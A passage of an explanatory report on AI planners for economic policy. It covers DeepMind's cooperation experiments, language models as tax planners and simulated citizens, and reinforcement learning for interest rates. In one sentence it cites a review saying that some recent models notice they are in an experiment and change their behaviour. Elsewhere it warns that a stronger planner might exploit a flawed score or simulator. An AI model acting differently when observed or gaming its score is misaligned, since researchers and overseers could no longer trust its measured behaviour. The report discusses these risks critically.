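The players were users of two crowdsourcing websites in the UK and the US. Koster and colleagues recorded no ages, incomes or political views, so we can't tell how the sample differs from either country's voters. They make no claim about any particular population. The stakes were also small, and a rich player who resents losing a few pence might react differently to losing a third of a salary.

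A larger gap is that the referee always knew how much each player had. A rule that pays players according to the fraction they give can't work without this information. Tax authorities constantly face this problem, because people can hide what they have. Suppose the rich player in the 10, 2, 2, 2 game could hide 8 coins and give the other 2. The liberal egalitarian rule would count this as giving everything. If the others also gave everything, the rich player would get 3.2 coins back and end with 11.2, more than they could earn honestly, whatever amount they gave.

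The game also assigned wealth by lottery, which suits a rule that corrects for unearned advantage, because the rich player had clearly done nothing to deserve the extra coins. People might vote differently if the 10-coin player had earned that position through effort or skill.

Players also couldn't save, fall into debt or leave. Each player got a new allowance every round, so one bad round did no lasting damage. When resources carry over, sharing rules can have effects that don't appear in this game. In the simulations in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), paying people in proportion to their contributions could amplify early advantages and keep those with little at a lasting disadvantage.

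The way the researchers presented the game may also have affected the result. Every session began with ten rounds of equal shares, and the screen then showed each referee's decision as a change from an equal split. Koster and colleagues tried adding some rounds of the libertarian rule beforehand and report that players still preferred the AI's rule. In DeepMind's summary of the work, they explain that players knew the referees only as A and B. Players did not know that one was an AI or hear its rule described in words, and either piece of information might have changed the vote.

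Finally, the players had no reason to manipulate the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will help train a rule may act differently to influence it. For example, rich players could refuse to give during the data collection, so that the planner would learn from their clones to treat rich players more generously. Taxpayers and lobbyists would have much more to gain from this than someone playing for £8.

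## Do AI-designed rules work on people in other experiments?

In the Democratic AI game, players got new coins every round, so a bad rule could never leave the group with nothing to share. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested a planner in a game without this protection, where four people depend on a common pool that can run out. Players earned far more under the planner than under three simple rules, but a short formula based on what the planner had learned did about as well.

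### A pool that can run dry

The pool starts full, with 200 coins. In each round, the planner hands out coins from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the returned coins by 1.4 and adds them to the pool. It lasts 40 rounds, though the players don't know this, and ends early if the pool runs out.

Suppose the planner always divides the whole pool equally. If everyone keeps 29% and returns the rest, the growth exactly refills the pool, and the group earns about 57 coins a round, or nearly 2,300 over the game. If everyone keeps half, the group earns 100 coins in the first round, but the pool then shrinks by 30% every round and its total earnings never exceed 333 coins. Each player is still tempted to keep more and rely on the others to refill the pool.

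The three simple rules all come from one formula. With R coins in the pool, a player's offer is

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (coins the player last returned / coins everyone last returned).

Setting w to 1 gives everyone an equal share, setting it to 0 makes offers proportional to what people returned, and a mixed rule sets it to 0.5. Suppose the players return 40, 30, 30 and 0 coins, which grow to 140. The equal rule offers each player 35. The proportional rule offers them 56, 42, 42 and 0. The player who gets 0 then has nothing to return in the next round, so they get nothing for the rest of the game. The mixed rule offers that player 17.5 coins.

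To train the planner, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games that people had played under various rules, and used the recordings to build behavioural clones of the players. The planner then learned to maximise the total coins the clones kept over 40 rounds. Unlike Democratic AI, which had learned from votes and had no memory, this planner could remember earlier rounds. The memory seems to have added little, because a version without it did only slightly worse.

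### What happened with people

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 for each rule:

| Rule | Total earnings | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the three simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
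| AI planner | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 35% or 55% |

The last figure is uncertain because of the published paper's wording. The paper reports that 65% of games lasted to the end and that "55% of these" had all four players. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and 55% of 26 is not a whole number. The 55% may therefore refer to all 40 games, which gives exactly 22.

The equal and mixed rules produced low Gini coefficients, but the pool usually collapsed and nobody earned much. The proportional rule kept the pool going about as long as the AI planner did, but often with only one player left. Groups earned more under the planner than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal, although the planner's training score contained no term for equality.

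### How the planner treated free riders

When the pool was low, the planner gave most of the coins to people who were likely to return them, and when the pool was nearly full, it shared the coins more equally. Koster and colleagues confirmed this in simulation by giving the planner false information about the size of the pool, which changed its offers.

The AI-designed rule also shut people out only briefly. A player who kept too much typically got nothing for one to five rounds, then a fairly large offer that gave them a chance to start returning coins. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round was in effect excluded for the rest of the game.

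### A formula that did as well

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It uses the same formula as before, but w now depends on the pool:

w = (R/200)^22.

With 200 coins in the pool, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 coins w is 0.32, and at 168 it is 0.02, which is almost the proportional rule. The researchers chose the exponent by trying about 100 values on the clones. A high exponent worked best because it lets the pool recover before the rule readmits anyone. If the rule brings people back too early, the offers they receive are too small for them to participate meaningfully.

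For example, suppose three players always return 80% of what they get. The fourth keeps everything in the first round, and returns 80% from then on whenever the offer is at least one coin. (The game doesn't let players return part of a coin.)

| Round | Coins in the pool | Offer to the fourth player | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 168 | 0.9 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 187 | 10.9 | 58.8 |
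| 4 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The fourth player misses one round, gets a small offer in the next, and is then back on equal terms. This recovery depends on the other players' generosity. If they returned only 71%, the pool would stay at about 150 coins, and the fourth player would remain shut out.

In a new experiment with 40 groups per rule, people earned more under the formula and the AI planner than under the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the first two. Earnings were most equal under the formula. The clones had predicted this, although the formula was not in their training data. This was a fairly easy test for the clones, because in any single round the formula just mixes equal and proportional shares, and their training data included many such mixtures.

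The researchers next trained new clones on 990 games, including games played under the AI planner and the formula, and used the clones to train a second planner. In a test with 80 groups per rule, people earned significantly more under this planner than under the formula, but their earnings were again less equal.

People rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the AI planner, and were more willing to play under it again. However, Koster and colleagues had told the formula's players how it worked, while the AI planner's players heard only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The formula's higher ratings may therefore partly reflect the explanation. Each group also rated only the rule it had just played under, whereas the players in Democratic AI had compared two rules and voted.

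A final experiment tested whether the planner's success would fade as players gained experience. Groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the second AI planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for that rule explained that everyone could keep 29% without shrinking the pool.

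These results make a good case for using an AI planner to find ideas, and a weaker one for letting it run the pool. The three original rules ignored the size of the pool, so part of the planner's large lead came from using that information. Once the researchers knew that it mattered, a formula with one adjustable number was enough, though they still needed the clones to choose that number.

### Starting from a random rule

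HCMD-zero addresses the problem of clones that learned under the wrong rule. In it, groups vote between two games played under the same rule. Balaguer and colleagues started with a random rule in the Democratic AI game. In each cycle, they trained clones on all the games so far to predict both contributions and votes, and the planner looked for a rule that won more of the clones' votes than its current one. In all but the final cycle, the planner stopped after 2,000 updates, which limited how far the rule could move from what people had experienced.

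For example, if players prefer a game in which the rich player happened to give more, the clones learn to vote for games like that. The planner can then search for a rule that makes such games more common.

The researchers stopped after seven cycles because the newest rule no longer gained much over its predecessors in simulated elections. Data collection had cost about $40,000.

People's behaviour seemed to shift as the rule changed. Clones from the second cycle were about 23% worse at predicting contributions in the fourth cycle than clones trained with fourth-cycle data, and clones from the third cycle were about 14% worse. Later clones also learned from more games, and the fourth-cycle clones had larger networks, which may explain some of the gap.

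In the final test, the rule won 54.3% of new players' votes in a contest with the liberal egalitarian rule. That lead narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p just under 0.06). The two rules did about equally well on group earnings and inequality.

The rule is stronger evidence for the method than the vote is. It closely resembled Democratic AI's rule, including the sharp penalty for giving less than about half, although it was developed with about a quarter as many games and no hand-picked opponent in training. The penalty grew during training. When the poorer players had 8 coins each and gave only 2, a rich player who gave nothing received about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle, but 6% after the seventh.

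If the method is used outside a laboratory, people have to live under its early rules, which may be bad. Balaguer and colleagues say that it suits only situations where collecting data under an unfinished rule is safe, and suggest that starting from simulated data might avoid the worst rules.

### A planner trained without human data

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used no human data in training. Simulated players with random starting habits took ten learning steps under a fixed rule, each changing their contributions in the direction that raised their own earnings. The planner then adjusted the rule to increase the group's earnings over all ten steps. It did this 5,000 times, with new players each time. Like MetaGrad, the planner calculated how its rule had affected the players' learning, but over ten steps instead of one.

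The researchers then tried the rule on 236 groups of four people, with allowances in the ratio 10 to 5 to 4 to 3. Each group played one game with equal shares of the fund, then two games under different rules. People earned more under the trained rule than under equal shares, random shares, or the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules.

Players who understood the libertarian rule would give everything, and the group would earn the most it could. The trained rule can beat it only by getting people to give more before they have worked this out. That fits with its training, which rewarded the planner for what happened while the players were still learning.

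The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the researchers present the human results only as curves with error bands. Dropouts were also a serious problem. A program that made random choices replaced anyone who left, and removing its choices afterwards meant discarding 39% of the responses. The program still affected the remaining data, because the other players had been responding to its random choices.

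### Changing who plays with whom

A planner can also change who interacts with whom without changing the payouts. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) put groups of 16 people in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperated, which cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, or defected, which cost nothing. The planner then suggested links to make or break, and the players could refuse.

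*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested simple bots that followed fixed instructions. This earlier experiment found that cooperation rose when the bots offered people a chance to cut ties with defectors. McKee and colleagues compared their planner with a version of this approach, which separates defectors from cooperators and links cooperators to one another.

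These are the shares of people cooperating in the final round:

| Changes suggested to players | Shirado and Christakis | McKee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Random | 68.1% | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from defectors | 79.4% | 61.2% |
| Introduce people to cooperators | 31.7% | – |
| AI planner | – | 77.7% |

In McKee and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of people cooperated at the start, and only the AI planner raised that share. It nearly always suggested links between cooperators and told defectors to drop links with each other. Early in the game, it also connected many defectors to cooperators, but it increasingly broke these links towards the end. Defectors therefore had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

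This did not punish defectors, who still earned at least as much as cooperators on average. McKee and colleagues take this as a sign that earnings can't fully explain why people cooperated, and suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to fit in may also matter.

As with the common pool, a simple rule could replace the neural network. The researchers wrote one that uses only the players' last choices and the round number. For example, the probability that it suggests breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector is 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule supported cooperation about as well as the AI planner. The researchers also tested whether people had cooperated merely because they had more links. They tried one rule that created about as many links as the AI planner but ignored people's choices, and another that created as many links as possible,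 and cooperation fell under both.

The finding about the number of links may help explain why introducing people to cooperators failed in Shirado and Christakis's experiment. Their bots only added links, which gave defectors more cooperators to exploit, whereas the AI planner also removed links and protected cooperators later in the game.

It is less clear why separating the two types raised cooperation in one experiment but not in the other. Shirado and Christakis's game lasted 30 rounds, and their bots also took part as players and always cooperated. Chance could have contributed too, since they tested the approach on only eight groups, which started with relatively low cooperation.

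### How the experiments compare

| Planner | Trained to increase | Simulated people | Tested on | Strongest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | Total earnings | Clones | 160 groups of 4 | Proportional offers | About 150% higher earnings |
| HCMD-zero | Votes | Clones, retrained each cycle | New groups of 4 | Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.3% of votes |
| Two-level | Total earnings | Players that learn to earn more | 236 groups of 4 | Fixed ways of sharing | Higher earnings, shown only as a curve |
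| Network | Players' wealth and quality of suggestions | Bots with formulas fitted to human data | 48 groups of 16 | Separating defectors | 77.7% cooperating, against 61.2% |

The AI planners had their largest advantage when they were compared with weak rules. The common-pool planner had a large lead over rules that didn't take the pool into account, while HCMD-zero barely beat a rule already known to be popular. Two studies turned the planner's behaviour into a simple rule and tested it on people. The simple rule did about as well as the planner, with the main exception that the second common-pool planner produced higher earnings. A fair test of an AI planner should therefore include a good simple rule from the start.

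The neural clones predicted the results of the common-pool experiments well, but Democratic AI's clones mispredicted which levels of inequality would favour its rule. The network and two-level planners used no neural clones and still worked on people, so imitating people in detail is not always necessary.

The experiments are not independent. Andrea Tacchetti and Jan Balaguer of DeepMind worked on all four planners, and outside teams don't seem to have repeated the human tests. The closest thing to an outside check was a second team's test of a hand-written rule, separating defectors, which did not show the rise in cooperation that the first team had reported. All the players were online volunteers in short games for small sums. Every game was about getting people to cooperate, which is only part of what a tax or welfare system has to do.

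More recent work has extended these ideas mainly in simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* puts a planner in charge of many overlapping resource pools, but its simulated players imitate one another according to a formula rather than behaving in ways learned from people.

*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) includes a human experiment, but it tests a prediction about behaviour, not a rule that an AI designed. Simulated players based on language models gave more to a common fund when a leader gave more, and also when the leader was forced to give rather than choosing to. The same pattern appeared among 120 people. However, the leader's contribution had a larger effect on the simulated players than on people (0.79 against 0.49), and forcing the leader to give had a smaller one (0.10 against 0.25). A planner that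 relied on the simulated players would have correctly predicted that both changes increase giving, but would have misjudged the size of each effect.

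## Can language models act as the planner and as the citizens?

A reinforcement-learning planner starts with no information about taxes or people, which is one reason it needs so many trials. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text, including economics textbooks and people's opinions about tax. Researchers have used language models both as the planner and as citizens. As the planner, a language model reads a list of past rules and their results, then proposes the next rule. As a citizen, it receives a short description of a person, called a persona, and chooses what that person would do, such as how many hours to work.

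A more capable language model should be a better planner, because the planner's job is to find the rules with the highest score. But it may be worse at simulating citizens, because that requires doing what a person would do, including making mistakes.

### A planner that reads its own results

Gasztowtt and colleagues, who found that the AI Economist's planner does not need to observe the economy, built their own planner from an off-the-shelf language model. It works in a loop:

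1. A prompt describes the game and explains what the model's numbers will do in it.
2. The prompt also lists every rule tried so far, with its score and some observations from the game.
3. The model proposes a new rule.
4. The agents, which are ordinary reinforcement learners, adjust to the rule. The program then adds the rule and its score to the list.

The model's weights never change, so everything it learns about the game is in the prompt. The researchers tried two small models from 2024 in the three games they had used to test bandit methods. These are the average final scores over ten runs, with the number of game steps each planner needed to settle:

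| Game | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 46.4 (36,000 steps) | 44.4 (51,000) | 44.7 (984,000) |
| Clean Up | 35.6 (90,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) |
| Escape Room | 25.3 (32) | 24.4 (34) | 23.5 (5,050) |

The step totals include the games used to score each rule but exclude those in which the agents adjusted to it. A game of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers scored each of the language model's rules over three games. GPT-4o mini therefore settled after about 12 rules, or about 36 scoring games, while the AI Economist needed nearly 1,000. The bandit method UCB scored slightly higher than both language models in Harvest and Escape Room, but it took far longer.

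Much of this speed came from the models' prior knowledge. When the researchers removed the description and asked for numbers that would maximise an unnamed function, both models did clearly worse in all three games. Harvest and Clean Up are published test games, so the models' training data may have included material about them. A tax problem that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

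The language models did worst in Clean Up. The AI Economist settled on a payment of about 2.75 for cleaning the river, and Gemini on about 2.0. Gasztowtt and colleagues noticed that the language models avoided extreme values, especially when the action to reward did not itself produce the planner's score. The models also tended to make only small changes to earlier rules, which can leave a planner stuck with mediocre rules.

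### A hundred workers with opinions about tax

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a language model as both the planner and the citizens. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The citizens were 100 workers, each with a persona and a fixed skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punish success, and another was a teacher who thought the wealthy should pay more.

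At each step, a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner starts from a flat tax or the US schedule, and once per tax year it can change the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The government shares the revenue equally. The planner's prompt summarizes incomes and utilities and includes the best schedules so far. It first encourages the model to try varied rates and later to stay close to the best ones. Removing the encouragement to try varied rates lowered welfare from 84.9% of the best level to 77.9%, and removing the instruction to stay close to good schedules lowered it to 63.0%.

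The workers also get advice in their prompts. In one example, the advice is to work more because cutting hours lowered the worker's utility. This helps the workers find their best response sooner, but they then behave partly like textbook maximisers because of the prompt.

As with the slow planners described earlier, the planner did better when it gave the workers time to adjust:

| Steps in a tax year | Welfare, as a share of the best level |
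|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The runs lasted about 23 to 47 tax years. The shortest run did as well as any, so the improvement didn't come from giving the planner more attempts.

The score adds up each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income. This gives more weight to the poor, but it also means the score can rise when people earn less, even if they are worse off. A worker with a utility of 80 and an income of 100 adds 0.8. If a tax led that worker to earn only 50 and have a utility of 50, they would add 1.0. Karten and colleagues report that the distribution of pre-tax incomes stayed stable, so this effect probably didn't drive their results, but a stronger planner might exploit it.

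### Did the language model beat the Saez formula?

*LLM Economist* claims in its abstract that the planner improved welfare relative to Saez schedules, but in its introduction it claims only that the planner reached similar welfare. In the results, the Saez schedules produced higher welfare than the planner in both settings that Karten and colleagues tested.

In the main setting, with seven brackets, the language model's schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal rates and the "Saez" schedule 114% higher. The researchers could not estimate a single elasticity, so they produced the "Saez" schedule by varying the rates in the language model's own schedule along a grid and keeping the best result, rather than by using the Saez formula in the usual way. In the second setting, with three brackets and workers without opinions about tax, they used the formula but again started from the language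 model's solution. They report that the planner came within 10–35% of the Saez optimum across the two settings.

The comparison therefore shows that the language model stopped short of a better schedule that a simple search nearby could find, much as Gemini did in Clean Up, but not that an economist with the formula would have beaten the model from scratch. The "best level" in "90% of the best level" is probably the best schedule that this search found, not a proven maximum, because the score of 193 is 90% of 214.

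Some of the 93% gain over the US rates may come from matching opinions that a language model wrote into the personas, rather than from better incentives to work. In the seven-bracket setting, a language model judges whether each persona would be satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. This penalty is large enough for a mismatch of one bracket to halve a worker's utility. In the example that Karten and colleagues plot, the planner's final schedule removed almost all of the penalty.

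### Elections among simulated workers

In a voting version, the workers elect a planner by majority vote at the end of every tax year. Each candidate publishes a tax schedule and its reasoning. One candidate reasoned that lower rates on middle incomes and a larger research rebate would attract founders, while teachers would accept a small tax rise on the highest incomes.

With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a good schedule won the vote and drifted when a poor one won.

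Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that voting added to the welfare gains. Their evidence is two plotted runs, with no average over repeated runs and no number for the size of the gain. This shows that elections can happen to produce good schedules, but not that they usually help. They also suggest that elections make the Lucas critique less of a problem, because the rules can change along with the economy.

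### A second tax planner

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, ran a similar experiment with 50 households over 120 simulated months. The households choose how much to work and spend, and review their past decisions every quarter. The language model qwen-turbo sets the tax rates. Measured by equality multiplied by productivity, its taxes did about as well as the US schedule and the Saez formula for the first 40 months, then better than both for the rest of the simulation.

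The simulated economy without taxes had the lowest productivity, and its unemployment was above 10%, compared with 2–5% under the three tax systems. In most economic models, people work more when they keep everything they earn. Wang and colleagues present the result as realistic, but it could equally mean that the simulated households respond to money in an unusual way.

Both tax studies also used language models as the planner and as the citizens. Citizens that share the planner's training may be easier for it to predict than people are, so a planner that does well in such a simulation could do worse with a real population.

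### Do simulated citizens behave like people?

The most encouraging evidence comes from the experiment in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* in which a leader contributed 2, 5 or 8 coins, either freely or under compulsion. The researchers ran each of the six versions three times with 100 simulated followers. Across the versions, the average contributions of the simulated and human followers had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

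A correlation can be this high despite the errors in effect size found in the same experiment. If people gave 3, 4 and 5 coins in three situations and simulated players gave 2, 5 and 8, the correlation would be exactly 1, although the simulated players reacted three times as strongly. The correlation is also based on only six averages, and three levels of leader contribution account for most of the differences between them, so a program that simply copied the leader would probably have produced a high correlation too.

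The same study found that the simulated followers' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona" problem in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* and argue that giving models diverse personas doesn't guarantee diverse behaviour. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed checked how much the simulated people varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among humans.

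A planner can make serious mistakes if its simulated workers lack this variety, even if their average is correct. Suppose real workers would retire at tax rates spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Raising the tax from 40% to 49% would then lead 45% of them to retire. If every simulated worker retires at 50%, none would retire after the same increase, but all of them would after another percentage point.

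Language models also get some averages of human behaviour wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, that simulated people mind losses less than real people do and care less about the future. They cite a 2024 test in which only two of nine models passed every check of basic economic competence. They add that recent models can sometimes tell that they are in an experiment and change their behaviour, a problem that researchers take care to prevent in human studies.

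In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town in Nepal, where the agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. About 13 simulated days later, these agents had spent only 3–4% of the money, compared with 20–50% in studies of human households. Thirteen days may be too short for a fair comparison, but a planner relying on these agents would conclude that cash payments do almost nothing for local businesses.

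When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but wages stayed flat and businesses changed only 0.3% of their prices, even though the agents could change them. Replacing the language model with another changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes, though that test had fewer runs.

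### The same market under five sets of rules

If the choice of model matters this much, it could also change which rule a planner prefers. Chupilkin (2026) tested this in *Artificial Institutions* with a market of four buyers and four sellers, each trading at most one item per round. The items were worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120, which comes from three trades, because the three buyers with the highest values value the items at 260 in total and the three sellers with the lowest costs can supply them for 140.

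Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and changed only the trading rules:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest offers.
- **Posted offers:** sellers name prices, and buyers choose one or pass.
- **Posted bids:** buyers name prices, and sellers choose one or pass.
- **Continuous double auction:** traders arrive one at a time and can accept the best offer available, post their own or pass.
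- **Bargaining:** the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's price is at least the seller's.

This is the share of the possible gain that each model's traders achieved, over ten markets of five rounds each:

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
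| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

Human traders respond to market rules, and mechanism design depends on this, so it is reasonable for simulated traders to respond to them too. But the best rules differed between models. A planner that tested the rules on Claude would choose the continuous double auction, which was the worst of the five for Gemini, while tests on any of the other three models would lead it to choose the call market. Chupilkin's experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show which model's traders are the most realistic.

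### What better models could fix

The planners in *LLM Economist* and *TaxAgent*, like those of Gasztowtt and colleagues, ran on models far weaker than the best of late 2026, so their poor search is the limitation most likely to fade. When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo, welfare rose from 90.0% to 97.8% of the best level, and with GPT-4o it reached 98.2%. However, they report a single figure for each model, and they seem to have changed the workers' model along with the planner's, so some of the gain could come from workers that were easier to plan for.

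Clearer evidence on language models as planners comes from problems without simulated people. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tested language models on writing rules for managing queues, such as which waiting job to serve next. On small problems with a known best answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's rules were essentially optimal. On one class of larger problems, it was the only one of four models to improve on existing methods. For a smaller system, the older GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that let the queues grow out of control. These problems cover only the easier half of a planner's task, because jobs in a queue don't change their behaviour in response to the rule.

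A planner can also improve by testing its ideas before choosing one. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a simulator of the US economy. Its households are behavioural clones trained on a government survey of what American families earn and spend, rather than personas. In one version, the language model chose taxes or pension rules directly. In the other, it proposed several options, ran each in the simulator and picked the best.

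When the planner set taxes to raise national output, testing them first left output 8.89% higher at the end of the simulation, or 10.29% higher if a pandemic struck during it. For pension rules, the gains were 2.05% and 2.69%. When Mi and colleagues made high welfare the goal instead, testing raised welfare by 34.40% but reduced output by 11.11%, because the planner chose higher and more progressive taxes and people worked less.

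The planner chose taxes with help from the same simulator that was used to evaluate them, so these gains show that the planner used the simulator well, not that the taxes would work in practice. The gains came mainly from people working more hours (13.29% more by the end in the version without a pandemic), and working hours are the weakest part of the simulator. In tests on real survey data, the clones predicted changes in a household's working hours only about 6% more accurately than a guess that everyone's hours change by the average amount. A better language model would not fix this, and might exploit the simulator's errors more thoroughly.

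More capable language models can be less realistic as simulated citizens. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study, language models played a public goods game in which they could also reward or punish one another, and models trained to reason at length became free riders. Textbook theory predicts this behavior for selfish players, but many of the people in the experiments described earlier cooperated.

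Models also tend towards textbook reasoning in auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined the plans that models wrote before bidding in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. GPT-5 formally derived this strategy in 55% of its plans, and GPT-4o in none. Whenever GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini derived it, they bid perfectly. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes derived the formula for a different kind of auction and bid too little. Few members of the public would derive either strategy. The researchers left such advanced models out of their main comparison because strong reasoning could hide the difficulties they wanted to study.

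A capable model could still learn to imitate less capable people if it had enough records of what people do. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) shows how much such records can matter. The researchers asked ten personas how they would behave under pandemic restrictions in the United Arab Emirates, and compared the answers with phone data on where people went. After the researchers adjusted the answers to fit earlier data, the average error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical method. Without the adjustment, the error was three times as large.

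Even the adjusted personas did worse than the statistical method in three of six categories: shopping for groceries, using public transport and staying at home. Their overall lead came from one category, trips to workplaces, and without it their average error would have been about 18% higher than the statistical method's. The adjustment also needs data on how people responded to similar restrictions, and a better language model would not supply such data for a tax that no country has tried.

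## Can reinforcement learning set interest rates?

Researchers have far more data on interest rates than on an untried tax, because central banks change rates often and decades of records show what happened next. Researchers can therefore fit a simulator to real history instead of inventing an economy based on wood and stone. It is harder to estimate what would have happened if the central bank had chosen other rates.

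### The central bank as a learner

In these models the planner is the central bank, and many governments have already delegated this job to an independent institution. Each quarter the bank observes inflation and the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. It then sets a short-term interest rate. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which lowers output and eventually inflation.

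The economist John Taylor proposed the best-known rule for this decision in 1993:

interest rate = r* + π* + 1.5 × (π − π*) + 0.5 × y.

Here π is inflation, π* is the central bank's target for it, and y is the output gap. The natural rate r* is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If r* and the target are both 2%, the Taylor rule sets a rate of 4% when inflation is on target and the output gap is zero. If inflation rises to 4% while output is 1% below its sustainable level, the rule gives 4 + 3 − 0.5, or 6.5%. The weight on inflation is above 1 because if the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just as prices were rising faster.

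A learning system also needs a score. Most studies use a loss, which the system tries to make as small as possible:

loss = a × (π − π*)² + b × y² + c × (change in interest rate)².

Squaring makes a two-point miss on the inflation target count four times as much as a one-point miss. The last term penalises abrupt changes in the rate. *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) sets a, b and c to 1, 4 and 2. Flak chose these weights so that each term would make up about a third of the Taylor rule's loss in the simulator. If the central bank in the example had just raised its rate by half a point, its loss for the quarter would be 4 + 4 + 0.5 = 8.5.

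Interest rates work slowly, which makes setting them a natural problem for reinforcement learning. In Flak's equations, which are fitted to US data, a rate one point higher lowers output by 0.1% in the next quarter and inflation by only 0.025 points. If the central bank keeps the rate one point higher for a year and inflation expectations stay the same, output ends up about 0.35% lower. A system that considered only next quarter's loss would find little benefit in changing the rate.

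### Twenty years of American data

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, describe their paper as the first to apply deep reinforcement learning to this problem. They worked in four steps:

1. They took quarterly US data from mid-1987 to mid-2007 and fitted two equations, one for inflation and one for the output gap. Each depends on recent inflation, output and interest rates.
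2. They fitted the equations twice, once as weighted sums (the linear economy) and once as small neural networks (the nonlinear economy). The networks had about 25% less squared error.
3. A reinforcement learning program set interest rates in each simulated economy, without being told the equations. It had a floor of zero on the rate, and its loss gave equal weight to inflation and the output gap and none to changes in the rate.
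4. They replayed the 20 years with the learned rules in place of the decisions of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. The replay kept the historical shocks, meaning the part of each quarter's inflation and output that the equations could not explain.

The paper's headline results come from the nonlinear economy, where the learned linear rules reduced the loss by more than 35% compared with the Federal Reserve's actual record, and the learned nonlinear rules reduced it by more than 43%. In the linear economy, the best learned rule reduced the loss by only about 6%, to 1.80, compared with 1.91 for the actual record and 1.96 for the Taylor rule.

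The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on which equations stand in for the United States, and so does the rule itself. The next table applies the simplest learned rules to two situations:

| Rule | Formula | Inflation 2%, output gap 0 | Inflation 4%, output gap −1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Learned in the linear economy | 1.14 + 2.54π + 0.42y | 6.2% | 10.9% |
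| Learned in the nonlinear economy | 0.86 + 1.35π + 0.78y | 3.6% | 5.5% |

The same program, trained on the same 20 years of data with the same goal, recommends a rate of either 5.5% or 10.9% in the second situation, depending on the description of the economy. A committee would have to decide which description to believe without help from the learning algorithm.

### Where the 43% comes from

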